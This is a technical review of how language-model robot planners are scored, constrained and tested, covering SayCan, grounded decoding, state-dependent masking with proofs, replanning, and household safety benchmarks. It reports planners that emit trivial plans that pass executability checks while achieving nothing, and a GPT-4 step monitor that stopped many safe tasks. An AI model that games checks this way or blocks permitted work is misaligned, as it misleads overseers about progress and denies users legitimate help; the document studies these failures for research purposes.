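The robot reaches for the plate, although its estimated chance of success is one in five. In general, the robot chooses the less feasible action whenever the ratio of language model scores in favour of that action (here 8 to 1) exceeds the ratio of feasibility scores in favour of the alternative (here 4.5 to 1).

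Choosing the grasp is reasonable if 0.2 is accurate and a failed grasp does no harm, because the grasp is still more likely to make progress than opening the door. But the rule ignores the harm a failure can do. Suppose a failed attempt does k times as much harm as progress does good. The expected value of the grasp is then 0.16 − 0.8k and that of opening the door is 0.09 − 0.1k, so opening the door is better once k exceeds 0.1, as it easily could if the plate might smash on the floor.

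Large preferences of this kind occur in practice. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a "winner-takes-all effect" in which planners that combined the two kinds of score dropped highly feasible skills because the language model rated another skill only marginally higher. The remedy was to flatten the language model's scores. For example, taking the square root of both probabilities in the table gives 0.18 for the grasp and 0.28 for the door. Flattening gives feasibility more weight, but it also weakens the language model's signal about which action is useful.

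### Scoring tokens instead of skills

SayCan has to score every skill at every step, which becomes expensive when commands combine many objects and places. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, apply the product to each token instead:

p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁, ℓ, s) ∝ p_LLM(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁, ℓ) · p_G(w₁…wₙ | s)

Here ℓ is the user's instruction, and p_G is a grounding function that scores unfinished commands. "Pick up" should score highly if the robot can pick up anything. Once the object's name appears, the score should stay high only for objects within reach. p_G resembles the lookahead methods that correct masking, but it estimates whether the text can become a feasible command rather than a well-formed one.

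In a direct comparison, SayCan succeeded on 64 percent of tasks and Grounded Decoding with beam search on 60 percent, but SayCan used about 26 times as many tokens. On the hardest of several simulated mazes, the success rate rose from 54 percent without grounding to 88 percent with grounding and beam search. In a real kitchen, a version of Grounded Decoding that used an object detector planned correctly for 58 percent of ambiguous requests such as "bring me a fruit", compared with 33 percent for SayCan.

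### When a score becomes a guarantee

A feasibility score guarantees executable actions only if it is exactly zero for every action whose preconditions don't hold. The product for such an action is then zero however strongly the language model prefers it, so it loses to any action with a positive product. If no action has a positive product, the program has to stop. Provided that the program recomputes the scores after each action, every action in the run is executable. (The robot's hand can still slip.)

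A feasibility score of zero masks out an action, but a small positive score doesn't guarantee that an impossible action will be rejected. When the score is multiplied by the language model's probability, an impossible action with a score of 0.001 still beats an action with a score of 0.9 if the model assigns it more than 900 times the probability.

SayCan's scores don't meet this condition. For picking up objects, Ahn and colleagues convert values of 0.2 or less to a score of 0 and values of 0.5 or more to a score of 1, and rescale the values between. They chose both thresholds empirically. If the value function gives an impossible grasp a value of 0.26, its score is 0.2, the same as the grasp in the table. A possible grasp with a value of 0.19 would score 0, so the robot would never try it.

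The score for placing an object is always 1, because Ahn and colleagues found that the language model reliably suggested placing only after picking up. `Place(Plate_1, Microwave)` would therefore score 1 even with the microwave door closed. "Done" has a fixed score of 0.1, so that the robot stops when nothing else is feasible. But its product cannot exceed 0.1, so it would rank below the grasp in the table even if that grasp were impossible.

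A more recent planner can have the same problem with whole plans. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) scores candidate plans partly by the fraction of skills whose preconditions hold when the plan reaches them. A plan with one impossible action out of eight scores 0.875 on this measure. The measure is useful for ranking candidates, but a guarantee would require rejecting every plan that scores below 1.

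### Reporting results back to the model

After each skill, SayCan appends the skill's label to the prompt whether or not the skill worked. If the robot fails to grasp the spoon, the language model still receives a history in which the robot has picked it up. The value functions may reflect the failure at the next step, but the language model gets no direct report of it.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gives the language model feedback as text, including whether the last skill succeeded and which objects are in the scene. The model can also ask questions, which a person answered in the experiments. In one demonstration, the robot failed to lift a purple block that was deliberately too heavy. When told this, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

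The main test consisted of 120 runs in a real kitchen. In some of them, people interfered so that skills failed.

| | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Drawer tasks, no interference | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Drawer tasks, with interference | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

Feedback clearly helped in these experiments, but people supplied the object lists in the kitchen, so a fully automatic system might do worse.

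*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) gives three reasons why robots need to replan. The original plan may be wrong, the controller may fail to carry out a correct plan, or the environment may change. Newer systems automate more of the response:

- In *Embodied Tree of Thoughts* (2025), a vision-language model judges every action from camera images. After a failure, the system reconstructs the scene and plans again from there.
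- In *Cybo-Waiter* (2026), a supervisor records which condition failed. The robot can look again, locate the object again, adjust its movement or insert a corrective step. It asks for a new plan only after using up a limited number of retries.
- In *VLCP* (2026), the model rewrites the robot's control code during the task. Across 75 pick-and-place episodes, it recovered from 27.3 percent of failures. A version that never looked again recovered from none, by construction.

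Current general-purpose models can also use feedback without a dedicated recovery system. *RobotWorld* (2026) describes cases in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 adjusted their actions after rejected commands or new observations, while Kimi and DeepSeek models lost track of the state. These are individual cases, and *RobotWorld* cautions that in one of them the adjustment may not have caused the success.

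*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) points out that replanning cannot solve the problem when a task exceeds a robot's physical abilities. It proposes to have a person do the difficult part and then update the plan.

### Errors in the feedback

Feedback helps only if it is accurate and the model uses it. Huang and colleagues report that their success detector sometimes missed a success, which led to unnecessary retries, and sometimes reported a success that had not happened. They also saw the language model ignore the object list and propose skills for objects that weren't there.

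False reports of success are the more dangerous error in the potato example. Suppose the gripper drops the spoon back into the microwave, but the detector reports that the spoon is on the counter. The believed state is now wrong, so the model goes on to put the plate in, close the door and switch the microwave on with the spoon still inside.

Even accurate feedback covers only what the system measures. *Body-Grounded Replanning for Physically Adaptive Manipulation* (2026) notes that a robot can make correct progress on a task while straining its joints or approaching their limits. A report that each step succeeded would omit the state of the joints.

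### Feedback comes after the attempt

A robot that learns from execution feedback that a drawer is closed can still open it, but feedback about metal in a running microwave comes too late to prevent sparks.

Retrying can even increase the total risk of damage. Suppose each attempt to pick up a plate succeeds 80 percent of the time, fails harmlessly 18 percent of the time and breaks the plate 2 percent of the time, independently of earlier attempts. A robot that keeps trying until it succeeds or breaks the plate raises its success rate from 80 to 97.6 percent (0.80/0.82). But its chance of breaking the plate also rises, from 2 to 2.4 percent, because each retry is another chance to break it. A benchmark that measured only task success would show a large improvement but not the added breakage.

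Preventing an error requires a check before the robot moves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, argues that checking a skill's preconditions can prevent failures from badly chosen skills more effectively than a more complex planner can. *MoMaStage* (2026) simulates the plan's effect on the robot's state before execution, replans only when an outcome invalidates the remaining steps, and checks every repaired plan the same way. Repaired plans need this check because a new plan that doesn't account for earlier changes can introduce new errors.

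### Feasible and permitted

Some descriptions of feasibility scoring claim that it also makes agents safer. The survey *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* says that SayCan filters out impractical steps such as "jump onto the table to grab a cup" in favour of "safer high-value actions". The claim is reasonable in that example, because a robot that tries to jump onto a table will probably fall and break something. Avoiding impossible actions also prevents other accidents, such as pushing a plate against a closed glass door.

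The potato example shows where the claim fails. Suppose the plate and the spoon are both in the microwave, and the door is closed:

| Action | Language model | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Toggle_on(Microwave)` | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| `Open(Microwave)`, to remove the spoon | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Both actions are almost certain to succeed, so the feasibility scores hardly affect the choice. Better estimates would not help, because the true feasibility of switching on the microwave is close to 1. A value function trained with a reward of 1 for completing the command would score this action highly, since the microwave does switch on.

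A planner that ranks whole plans by feasibility, meaning their chance of completion, can choose an unsafe plan over a safe one. Heating the potato with the spoon inside takes six actions, and removing the spoon first brings the total to eight. If each action succeeds 95 percent of the time, the unsafe plan finishes 74 percent of the time and the safe one 66 percent.

An engineer can add a separate safety score, as Huang and colleagues did in the Grounded Decoding experiments. In box-packing tasks, red boxes and knives represented hazards, and a hand-written rule gave a score close to zero to any command containing "red" or "knife". On one of these tasks, success rose from 5 percent without grounding to 100 percent with both the feasibility score and the safety rule. This shows that a score can steer the model away from a named hazard. However, Huang and colleagues kept the penalty slightly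 above zero to prevent the joint probability from becoming zero, so the system could still select a forbidden command.

The rule also checks the words of the command instead of the state of the kitchen, so it would penalise a command to move a knife out of a child's reach. If a spoon were in the microwave, adding "spoon" to the list would penalise `Pick_up(Spoon)`, which removes the hazard, but not `Toggle_on(Microwave)`, which does not mention the spoon.

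## Plans that are executable by construction

A decoder can guarantee that a plan is executable if it tracks the state and masks every token that could lead only to actions the state rules out. This guarantee depends on the decoder having a correct description of the actions and a correct record of the state. Neither a fixed grammar nor SayCan's feasibility scores can guarantee that a plan is executable.

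### A mask that changes with the state

The decoder starts with a transition model M and a believed state s. Before each action, it lists the applicable actions, meaning those whose preconditions hold:

A(s) = { a : s satisfies pre(a) }

While the language model writes an action, the decoder allows only tokens that can still lead to an action on this list. If u is the part of the action written so far, the allowed set is

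C(s, u) = { v ∈ V : uv is a prefix of the text of some a in A(s) }

When the action is complete, the decoder calculates the next state, s′ = M(s, a), and makes a new list. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to household tasks. Its transition model is written in PDDL (planning domain definition language), a standard notation for the kind of preconditions and effects that Nilsson and Fikes used.

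In the microwave example, both plates start on the counter and the spoon is in the closed microwave. Assume that plates can go only on the counter or in the microwave.

| Believed state | Applicable actions | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave closed and off, hand empty | `Open(Microwave)`, `Toggle_on(Microwave)`, `Pick_up(Plate_1)`, `Pick_up(Plate_2)` | `Open(Microwave)` |
| Microwave open, hand empty | `Close(Microwave)`, `Pick_up(Plate_1)`, `Pick_up(Plate_2)`, `Pick_up(Spoon)` | `Pick_up(Plate_1)` |
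| Microwave open, robot holding `Plate_1` | `Close(Microwave)`, `Place(Plate_1, Microwave)`, `Place(Plate_1, Counter)` | `Place(Plate_1, Microwave)` |
| Microwave open, `Plate_1` inside, hand empty | `Close(Microwave)`, `Pick_up(Plate_1)`, `Pick_up(Plate_2)`, `Pick_up(Spoon)` | `Close(Microwave)` |
| Microwave closed and off, `Plate_1` inside | `Open(Microwave)`, `Toggle_on(Microwave)`, `Pick_up(Plate_2)` | `Toggle_on(Microwave)` |
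| Microwave on | `Toggle_off(Microwave)`, `Pick_up(Plate_2)` | `Toggle_off(Microwave)` |

This is the plan that heats the potato next to the spoon. Every action in it is applicable, because no precondition mentions metal.

After `Pick_up(`, the decoder masks out `Spoon` while the door is closed and allows it once the door is open. A fixed schema cannot make this distinction. In *Impact of decoding methods in LLMs on the correctness of agent action*, Omelchenko and Strukov (2025) had language models plan for an agent in a simulated grid world where a key may be inside a box. Their JSON schema guaranteed the format of every plan, but it would accept a plan that picks up the key before opening the box that holds it.

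An applicable action can still be useless. Suppose the model picks up `Plate_1` first and then writes `Place(Plate_1, ` while the microwave door is still closed. The only continuation is `Counter`, so the robot puts the plate back where it was. `Open(Microwave)` was available one step earlier, but the decoder, like an ordinary grammar mask, does not look ahead.

### Why every plan is executable

The proof shows, by induction on the number of complete actions, that each action's preconditions held immediately before it and that the decoder's current state is the one the transition model predicts.

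The claim holds trivially before the first action. Suppose it holds after i actions, in state sᵢ. The decoder appends only tokens that keep the text a prefix of some action in A(sᵢ), so any action a that it completes is in A(sᵢ), and the preconditions of a hold. M(sᵢ, a) is therefore defined, and the decoder uses it as sᵢ₊₁, so the claim holds after i + 1 actions. The end marker is available only between actions, so every finished plan is executable under the transition model.

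A token limit is less of a problem for executability than for well-formedness. If the limit cuts the text off mid-action, the program can discard the fragment, and the complete actions before it are still executable.

The proof does not show that the plan achieves anything. `Open(Microwave); Close(Microwave)`, repeated any number of times, is executable. To guarantee that plans are also goal-achieving, the decoder has to withhold the end marker until the goal holds and avoid actions that put the goal out of reach. Let Rₖ(s) be true if some sequence of at most k actions leads from s to the goal:

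R₀(s) is true if s satisfies the goal

Rₖ(s) is true if R₀(s) is true, or if Rₖ₋₁(M(s, a)) is true for some a in A(s)

With k actions left, the decoder keeps an action a only if Rₖ₋₁(M(s, a)) is true. If the goal is within reach at the start, it stays within reach after every action, by the same argument that shows SWYB finishes within its token budget. R is hard to calculate because the decoder may have to consider a very large number of states.

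### From the transition model to the kitchen

The proof is about a description of a kitchen. Albinhassan and colleagues give two conditions under which its conclusion carries over to the environment itself:

- The transition model must be sound. Whenever it says that an action's preconditions hold, the action must really be possible and have the effects the model describes.
- The believed state must be correct on every fact the plan depends on, including which physical object each name refers to.

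If both conditions hold and nothing else changes the kitchen while the plan runs, a second induction shows that the believed state and the true state still agree after every action. If someone shuts the microwave door between two actions, the two states no longer agree.

The kitchen model in this example is unsound for many real robots. It lets the robot open the microwave while holding a plate, because `Open(x)` doesn't require an empty hand. A robot that opens doors with its only gripper cannot do this. The model also lets the robot switch on a microwave that isn't plugged in.

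An error in the believed state can block a necessary action as well as allow an impossible one. Suppose the camera reports that the microwave is open when it is closed. The decoder then allows `Place(Plate_1, Microwave)` as soon as the robot holds the plate, and the arm pushes the plate against the glass. The decoder also masks `Open(Microwave)`, the action that would solve the problem, because an open door cannot be opened again.

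Small errors in perception compound, just as failures of single actions do. If a plan depends on ten facts and the robot gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it gets all ten right only about 82 percent of the time. This holds even if the plan is always executable under the transition model.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest tracking several possible states instead of one. A cautious decoder could then allow an action only if its preconditions hold in every tracked state. If the robot could not tell whether the microwave was open, the decoder would mask opening it, closing it and putting anything into it, so the robot would have to look again first.

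### Why a single automaton would need 107 terabytes

Masking inapplicable actions takes little memory, because the decoder needs only the current state. Looking ahead takes much more, because the decoder works backwards from the goal through every state a plan might pass through, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. If we ignore temperature and stacking, a microwave and three movable objects have 60 possible states, while a microwave and ten movable objects have more than 18,000.

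Yidou-Weng and colleagues' planner, Meta-Ctrl, uses Ctrl-G's lookahead, which estimates how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. The direct way to apply this in VirtualHome, the simulated household that Huang and colleagues also used, would be to build a single automaton that reads tokens and tracks both the format of the text and the state of the house. It would contain a copy of the format automaton for every state of the house. For a median task, it would have 350 million states, and the lookahead's backward calculation would need 107 terabytes of memory.

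However, the state of the house does not change while the model is halfway through writing an action, so Meta-Ctrl uses two automata. One reads tokens and checks the format. The other reads whole actions and tracks facts such as what each hand holds and which appliances are open, on or plugged in. The total number of states is now the sum of the two automata's states instead of the product. That total is 57,000, and the calculation needs 1.6 gigabytes of memory.

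To score a token, Meta-Ctrl considers every action a that the text so far, x, could turn into:

p(valid | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · p(format | x, a) · p(rules and goal | a₁, …, aₗ₋₁, a)

The first factor is the probability that the text becomes action a. The second is the probability that the format stays correct. The third is the probability that a plan starting with the completed actions a₁ to aₗ₋₁, followed by a, satisfies every encoded precondition and reaches the goal. This factorization is exact only if each sequence of actions can be written in tokens in exactly one way, which the format automaton enforces. As in Ctrl-G, hidden Markov models estimate the probabilities, and errors in these estimates do not break the guarantee.

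Meta-Ctrl looks at most 40 actions ahead, which was enough for all but one of the benchmark's 880 reference plans. Building the automata takes about 3 seconds per task. After that, the model generates tokens about as fast as it does without constraints.

### Plans that run and achieve nothing

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 342 tasks in VirtualHome and 100 in BEHAVIOR, another simulated household. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of plans that achieved the goal, followed by the percentage that the simulator could run to the end.

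| Method | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no constraint | 21.3 / 23.6 | 10 / 16 |
| Language model, format automaton only | 1.4 / 97.3 | 12 / 20 |
| Language model, both automata, ordinary mask | 81.7 / 87.5 | 33 / 85 |
| Language model, both automata, untrained lookahead | 90.7 / 97.7 | 36 / 89 |
| Meta-Ctrl in full, with trained lookahead | 90.4 / 97.7 | 34 / 89 |
| Search through the action automaton, no language model | 83.8 / 93.1 | 31 / 77 |
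| Classical planner with the benchmark's own PDDL model | 47.2 / 84.6 | 13 / 37 |

With the format automaton alone, almost every VirtualHome plan ran, but almost none achieved its goal. Yidou-Weng and colleagues explain that the model drifted towards the shortest well-formed output, which runs without errors because it does hardly anything. In their example, from a related test where the model lists intermediate states instead of actions, the model was asked to turn on a light and wrote only that the character should be next to it. This was already true, so the simulator accepted the plan and the light stayed off. The full version of Meta-Ctrl wrote that the light should be plugged in and then on. It cannot end a plan before the goal is reached, because its lookahead gives any such ending a probability of zero.

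This explains why the plans ran, but not why the model solved fewer tasks than it did without the constraint. As with Ray's calendar calls, an exact mask alone does not account for the drop. If both runs used the same prompt and always took the most probable token, the grammar must have rejected the exact text of most of the plans that had worked, perhaps over a detail such as spacing. The format automaton made little difference on BEHAVIOR, so enforcing a format does not always cause such a collapse.

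The effect of the preconditions is clearer on a third benchmark, WAH-NL. Without constraints, Llama 3.1 8B achieved none of the 100 goals, and 1 percent of its plans ran. Adding the format automaton changed neither figure. With the precondition automaton as well, all the plans ran and 47 percent achieved the goal. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues ran plans from ProgPrompt, an earlier prompt-based planner, 91 of 100 failed while picking something up or putting it down, for example because the robot's hands were full or a container was closed.

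The execution rate on VirtualHome was still short of 100 percent, at 97.7. Yidou-Weng and colleagues list eight plans that the benchmark's checker rejected even though they followed the prompt's rules. Eight plans out of 342 would account for the whole shortfall. In four, the prompt offered an action for plugging things in that the checker did not recognise. In the other four, the task had no goal and the checker rejected the empty plan. The first four are a small example of an unsound model, because the automaton allowed an action that the environment did not support.

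All four methods that use the action automaton have the same formal guarantee, but their execution rates on VirtualHome range from 87.5 to 97.7 percent. The guarantee covers only the rules in the automaton, and the simulator evidently checks others. Lookahead helps the model satisfy some of these other rules by steering it towards more sensible plans.

Without constraints, Qwen3-8B achieved the goal in 50.8 percent of VirtualHome tasks, more than twice as often as Llama 3 8B. With both automata and the untrained lookahead, the difference disappeared, and each model succeeded in 90.7 percent of tasks. Training the lookahead did not raise this figure. Some tasks require plugging something in, but the language model never generated that action in about 100 million sampled tokens, so a lookahead model trained on its output assigns this necessary step almost no probability.

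### Constraints need search

Even if every available action is executable, the decoder still has to find a sequence that reaches the goal. Meta-Ctrl does this by working backwards from the goal. Another approach is to try out many plans and compare the states they end in.

In *SEM-CTRL*, Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2025) combined search with a state-dependent mask for Blocksworld, a puzzle in which an agent restacks blocks into a target arrangement. Their grammar attaches logical conditions to its rules, so the rule for picking up a block applies only when the hand is empty. They left the goal out of the grammar so that one grammar would work for every Blocksworld problem. As they point out, picking up a block and putting it down again is valid but may not solve the problem.

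SEM-CTRL leaves the goal to Monte Carlo tree search, which extends many partial plans and spends more effort on the promising ones. Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents uses the same method. At each step, the search picks the allowed token v that maximises

Q(v) + c · p(v) · √N / (1 + N(v))

Q(v) is the average score of the plans tried through v so far, and p(v) is the probability of v after masking. N is the number of visits to the current point, and N(v) is the number of times the search has chosen v there. The constant c determines how much the search explores. At first the search mostly follows the language model's preferences, but the scores matter more as it gathers results.

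In the household version, a plan that reaches the goal gets a fixed positive score. Any other plan scores −h − λ · n, where h estimates how far its final state is from the goal, n is the plan's length and λ is a constant. A plan that repeatedly opens and closes the microwave therefore scores worse as it gets longer.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with and without each component. The Blocksworld figures come from 50 problems.

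| | Blocksworld, Llama 1B | Blocksworld, Llama 70B | VirtualHome, Qwen3.5-27B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 30 | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| State-dependent mask only | 6 | 40 | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| Search only | 12 | 46 | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| Both | 76 | 98 | 99.0 | 95.5 |

In VirtualHome, either the mask or search was enough on its own. In ALFWorld, another household simulator, each alone solved under a third of the tasks, while the two together solved over 95 percent. Albinhassan and colleagues attribute the difference to harder planning in ALFWorld, where successful plans needed up to 30 actions, compared with at most eight in VirtualHome. With only the mask, the model generates long plans that can be executed but don't complete the task, while search without the mask uses its search budget on plans that can't be executed.

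If a solution exists, the probability that the search finds it approaches one as the number of attempts grows, but the experiments stopped each search after 250 seconds. If the search had found no solution by then, it returned its best executable plan, which didn't reach the goal.

On the full set of 600 Blocksworld problems, SEM-CTRL solved 74.0 percent with Llama 1B and 96.8 percent with Llama 70B. The reasoning model o4-mini solved 98.5 percent without any constraint, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 70B result. So a strong unconstrained model can match the success rate of a constrained one on problems like this, but without the guarantee that every plan obeys the rules.

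### Where the remaining failures arose

The Blocksworld prompts describe the starting arrangement, but the household agent has to find out what is in the house. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, a vision-language model first explores the rooms and proposes facts such as "the apple is in the fridge". The program accepts a fact only if views from several positions support it or a physical test, such as picking up the object, succeeds. The agent then plans from the accepted facts without looking again.

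Most of the remaining failures came from this first phase. Averaged over three model sizes, the agent failed to build an adequate record in 2.3 percent of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5 percent of ALFWorld tasks. It had a usable record but failed to reach the goal in only 1.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks and no VirtualHome tasks. When the record was inadequate, sometimes the agent had looked in the right place but missed a small object, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop, and sometimes it had run out of steps before looking there. The planner cannot recover from either problem, because it can only use objects in the record.

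Yidou-Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern with a real robot arm. They ran three tasks 20 times each: putting a toy donut in a canister, picking up a block from under another object, and stacking dishes by size. All 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans were valid for the table as detected by the robot's perception system, compared with 3 of the unconstrained model's. But the robot completed only 51 of the 60 attempts. Four failed because of perception errors and five failed during execution, where grasping was the main difficulty.

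### Missing and excessive preconditions

Someone has to supply the preconditions. Yidou-Weng and colleagues could derive 82 percent of them from VirtualHome's prompts alone, which list properties of each object, such as whether it opens or has a plug. For BEHAVIOR, whose prompts do not list these properties, they could derive 24 percent. They supplied some of the missing information from the benchmark's public catalogue of object types and five general rules, such as that buckets have no lids.

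The resulting automaton was too strict for some tasks. It rejected 17 of the 100 reference plans, each because of one action. Some of those plans "open" a bucket, which the benchmark allows but the rule about lids forbids. Yidou-Weng and colleagues kept the rule because it is true of real buckets.

If the transition model omits a precondition, the decoder can allow an impossible action, and the guarantee fails in the real environment. If the model adds an unnecessary precondition, every plan is still executable, but the decoder may find no plan at all. Meta-Ctrl then falls back to checking only the format, so those tasks lose the guarantee. This fallback makes sense on a benchmark, where a failed attempt does no harm, but a kitchen robot could output `Decline()` instead.

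To achieve a goal, a model also needs more than the preconditions. On BEHAVIOR, 89 percent of the plans from Llama 3 8B with Meta-Ctrl ran to the end, the same share as for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without constraints. But the Llama plans achieved the goal in only 34 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for the Claude plans. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute the lower success on BEHAVIOR to world knowledge that the prompts leave out. A larger model is more likely to have that knowledge already.

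### Handing the problem to a classical planner

Once a transition model, a starting state and a formal goal exist, a program can plan without a language model. *LLM+P* (2023) uses a language model only to translate the user's description into a PDDL file and the resulting plan back into ordinary language. A classical planner searches for the plan itself. On a set of robot planning problems, LLM+P found optimal plans for most, while language models alone failed to find even a feasible plan for most.

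A sound classical planner guarantees that its plan is executable and achieves the goal under the file it receives. An optimal planner also guarantees that no better plan exists by the measure it optimizes, which neither masking nor tree search guarantees. If the translation into that file is wrong, the planner correctly solves a different problem from the one intended. Albinhassan and colleagues warn that PDDL models written by language models can look plausible and still be wrong. Their experiments and Meta-Ctrl's largely avoided this risk because the benchmarks supplied the goals in formal notation.

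Yidou-Weng and colleagues object that LLM+P gives up the language model's common sense. In the kitchen example, either slice of potato satisfies the stated goal, and the plans for `Plate_1` and `Plate_2` are equally long, so a classical planner may pick the slice the user didn't mean. A language model given the user's request may choose the right plate. Stating the goal more precisely could also fix this.

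They gave Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, the benchmark's own PDDL model, which contains more information than Meta-Ctrl's automata. Fast Downward found a plan for nearly every problem it received, but it achieved the goal in only 47.2 percent of VirtualHome tasks and 13 percent of BEHAVIOR tasks. The plans failed because the PDDL model or its goals did not match the simulator, so the low scores, which at first seem to support the objection, are evidence against those models rather than against classical search.

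A fairer baseline is to search Meta-Ctrl's own action automaton without a language model. This search achieved the goal in 83.8 percent of VirtualHome tasks, compared with 90.4 percent for Meta-Ctrl. When the task was to list intermediate states, Meta-Ctrl scored higher on VirtualHome (89.9 percent to 72.5 percent), but the search without a language model scored higher on BEHAVIOR (52 percent to 36 percent). Adding the language model can therefore improve or worsen results, depending on the task.

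In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan and colleagues score plans with Fast Downward's estimates of the distance to the goal, but they do not report how well Fast Downward would have planned on its own from the same starting states. Their results show that a mask needs search on long tasks, but not that the search needs a language model once the starting state and the goal are in formal notation.

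## Why executable plans can still be hazardous

The plan that heats the potato next to the metal spoon is well-formed, executable and goal-achieving, and it still makes the microwave spark. This is not a quirk of a toy kitchen. It follows from four premises:

1. A restriction removes only the plans that break the rules it encodes.
2. Some hazardous plans break no rule about format, preconditions or the goal.
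3. The planner chooses among the remaining plans by likelihood, by progress towards the goal, or by both.
4. Neither likelihood nor progress measures hazard.

The restrictions do not guarantee a safe plan. A particular planner might still choose a safe plan every time, because of its model's training or because nothing it can do in the kitchen is harmful.

### When a restriction makes every planner safe

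For a fixed starting state, let R be the set of plans that a restriction permits and S the set of plans that are safe from that state. The restriction guarantees that every planner obeying it is safe if and only if R ⊆ S.

Restricting a planner to a set R of permitted plans guarantees safe output if and only if every plan in R is safe. If R contains a hazardous plan π, a planner that outputs π for every input obeys the restriction and is unsafe.

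An ordinary language model can occasionally output π because it gives every token a probability above zero. If a mask is the only restriction on sampling, every finite plan it permits has some chance of being generated. If π has a chance of one in a million, robots that together make a million plans a day will carry it out about once a day. A decoder that always takes the most probable token may never output π, but that depends on the model's probabilities, not on the mask.

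A system that enforces the format, the preconditions and the goal together can still permit the spoon plan.

### Harmless actions in a harmful order

The spoon plan becomes dangerous at one action, switching on the microwave, but other plans are dangerous even though no single action in them is. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes 50 long tasks of this kind. In one, a robot must turn on a tap and put toilet paper in the bin, and it has to close the tap within two steps to avoid flooding the bathroom. If the robot finds the paper, picks it up, finds the bin and drops the paper in before it returns to the tap, it floods the room, even though the preconditions of every action hold. A transition model that records only whether the tap is on cannot detect this hazard, because it represents the tap the same way after two steps of running water as after twenty.

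The order of actions can matter even when the final state is the same. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a robot puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate. A check at the end finds an apple on a clean plate, just as it would if the robot had wiped the plate first.

Yin and colleagues tested nine agent designs, all using GPT-4, on their long tasks. KARMA, an agent with separate short-term and long-term memories, completed 70 percent of the tasks safely and 11 percent unsafely, and failed to complete 19 percent. Lota-Bench completed 49 percent safely and 28 percent unsafely. CoELA completed only 2 percent unsafely, but it failed to complete 96 percent.

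Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4 inspect each planned step and stop the robot if the step looked unsafe. This blocked some dangerous instructions but also stopped many safe tasks. It hardly helped on long tasks, as one would expect if no single step looks dangerous.

### Testing the model's own judgement

A language model may give safe plans a higher probability than unsafe ones, because it has learned from many texts about hazards such as metal sparking in a microwave. CAPSafe, the benchmark that supplied the potato task, tests how much such knowledge helps models avoid unsafe plans.

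Farag and colleagues tested models separately on judging single actions and on planning whole tasks. Both tests use a list of 41 causes of hazard, each consisting of an action, the kinds of object involved and, usually, the properties that make the action dangerous. For example, wiping a stove burner with a cloth is dangerous if the burner is hot. Farag and colleagues edited such properties in 181 simulated rooms so that the same action was safe in one version and unsafe in another. Models then classified 500 safe and 500 unsafe cases.

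The planning part has 243 task instances, which need about 22 steps on average. The model receives a complete written description of the scene, with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, and writes the whole plan before anything runs. A text-based simulator with preconditions and effects for every action then executes the plan. A safety checker examines the state before each action and at the end. No camera is involved, so a failure cannot result from an object the robot did not see.

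Farag and colleagues tested five prompts on nine models. The simplest prompt contained two worked examples without hazards. Others added examples of avoiding hazards, guidelines that summarised the benchmark's hazards, or both. The most detailed included both and asked the model to review its plan for hazards before execution.

The models were good at recognising hazards. Gemini-3-pro identified 99.2 percent of the unsafe actions, although it also flagged 22.7 percent of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B had the best overall accuracy, at 92.6 percent. Safe planning was harder. Gemini-3-pro completed 78.19 percent of tasks safely with the fullest prompt but only 35.8 percent with the plainest. The next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached at most 63.8 percent with any prompt.

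A task that is not completed safely may have ended in a hazard or simply failed. The table separates these outcomes as percentages of tasks, calculated from the published rates of success, safety and safe success.

| Model and prompt | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Failed without a hazard | Failed with a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro, plainest | 35.8 | 57.6 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
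| Gemini-3-pro, fullest | 78.2 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, plainest | 25.9 | 56.4 | 5.3 | 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, fullest | 63.8 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, plainest | 25.1 | 58.0 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, fullest | 48.1 | 12.8 | 21.8 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, plainest | 11.9 | 18.1 | 25.5 | 44.4 |

With the plainest prompt, Gemini-3-pro and Qwen3-4B each avoided all hazards in 37.4 percent of tasks. Gemini-3-pro completed almost all of those tasks, while Qwen3-4B failed at about two thirds of them. A safety rate alone would therefore make a planner that gets little done look as good as one that works safely.

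The unsafe completions provide more examples like the spoon plan. The simulator applies an action's effects only if the action succeeds, so the successful actions in an unsafe completion form an executable plan that achieves its goal and causes a hazard. Gemini-3-pro produced such a plan for 140 of the 243 tasks with the plainest prompt and for 29 with the fullest prompt.

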